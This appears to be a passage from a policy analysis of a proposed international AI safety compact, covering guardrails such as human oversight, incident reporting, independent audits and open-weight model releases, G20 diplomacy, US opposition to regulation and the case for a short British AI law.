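|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in | How quickly staff notice a fault, and whether they can stop the system |
| Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly | Whether a company's records contain incidents it didn't report |
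| Independent experts check how developers manage the risks | Who chooses the experts, and what they may see and publish |
| AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Who can buy or download the model |

The last guardrail may be the hardest to negotiate. A strict version would stop companies from releasing the weights of their most capable models, which is how Chinese companies have won users around the world. A looser version would allow these releases but do nothing about another campaign like the PaperCut one.

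The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States will hand the presidency to Britain. ABC News reports that Burnham hopes leaders will approve the compact at their Manchester summit in November 2027, eleven months after Metreweli called self-improving AI "imminent".

The G20 also works by consensus, and its declarations aren't legally binding. Its members include the United States and China, which an agreement on AI needs, but also Russia, which Metreweli had just accused of sabotage and assassination attempts. Britain, China, the United States and more than 20 other countries supported the Bletchley declaration of 2023, partly because it required little of them. Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration from a later summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

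### Whether one country can act alone

Metreweli argued that "No nation can make this exponential tech safe alone", because a model released anywhere "can pose a risk everywhere". The PaperCut campaign is an example, since no British law could have kept the Chinese model used in it off the internet. Chinese models are also spreading through ordinary business. The Record (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that large American companies use them, and that two congressional committee chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work. That might protect a government department, but criminals could still use the models.

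The claim is less true of defence. Britain can take old machines off the internet without China's agreement. The latest Budget provided another £500 million for testing AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A National Cyber Action Plan is due on 9 December. Measures like these reduce the harm an unsafe model can do in Britain, though they won't make AI safe.

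The claim also makes responsibility sound more evenly shared than it is. Nearly all the companies with the most capable models are in the United States or China, so an agreement between those two governments would cover most of the danger from those models. The best open-weight models trail the strongest closed ones by some months. If both governments delayed a dangerous model, defenders would have that much longer to find flaws and install patches.

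The American government is the biggest obstacle to Burnham's plan. Trump said in early November that he didn't "mind guardrails" if they left the United States ahead of China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A compact of voluntary standards, hotlines and incident reports might be compatible with both statements, but one that gave independent experts a legal right to enter American laboratories almost certainly wouldn't be.

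Some British politicians want domestic legislation first. A parliamentary committee called in September for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In its 2024 manifesto, his party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

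There are good reasons to hesitate over a strict law. Britain is a small part of these companies' market, so a company could release its models there late or not at all, as Apple and Meta did with some AI features in the European Union. Companies also give the AI Security Institute a lot of access voluntarily, and they might start showing it only what the law requires.

But voluntary testing works poorly when a company has something to hide. A short British law could require developers to report serious incidents and to give the institute access to their most capable models before releasing them in Britain. Neither duty needs the G20's approval, and the EU and California already require some incident reports without driving the companies away. The law couldn't control downloads of DeepSeek's models or set up a hotline to Beijing. But Britain would be in a stronger position in Manchester if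 it had already tried the rules itself than if it asked other countries to accept checks that are still optional at home.
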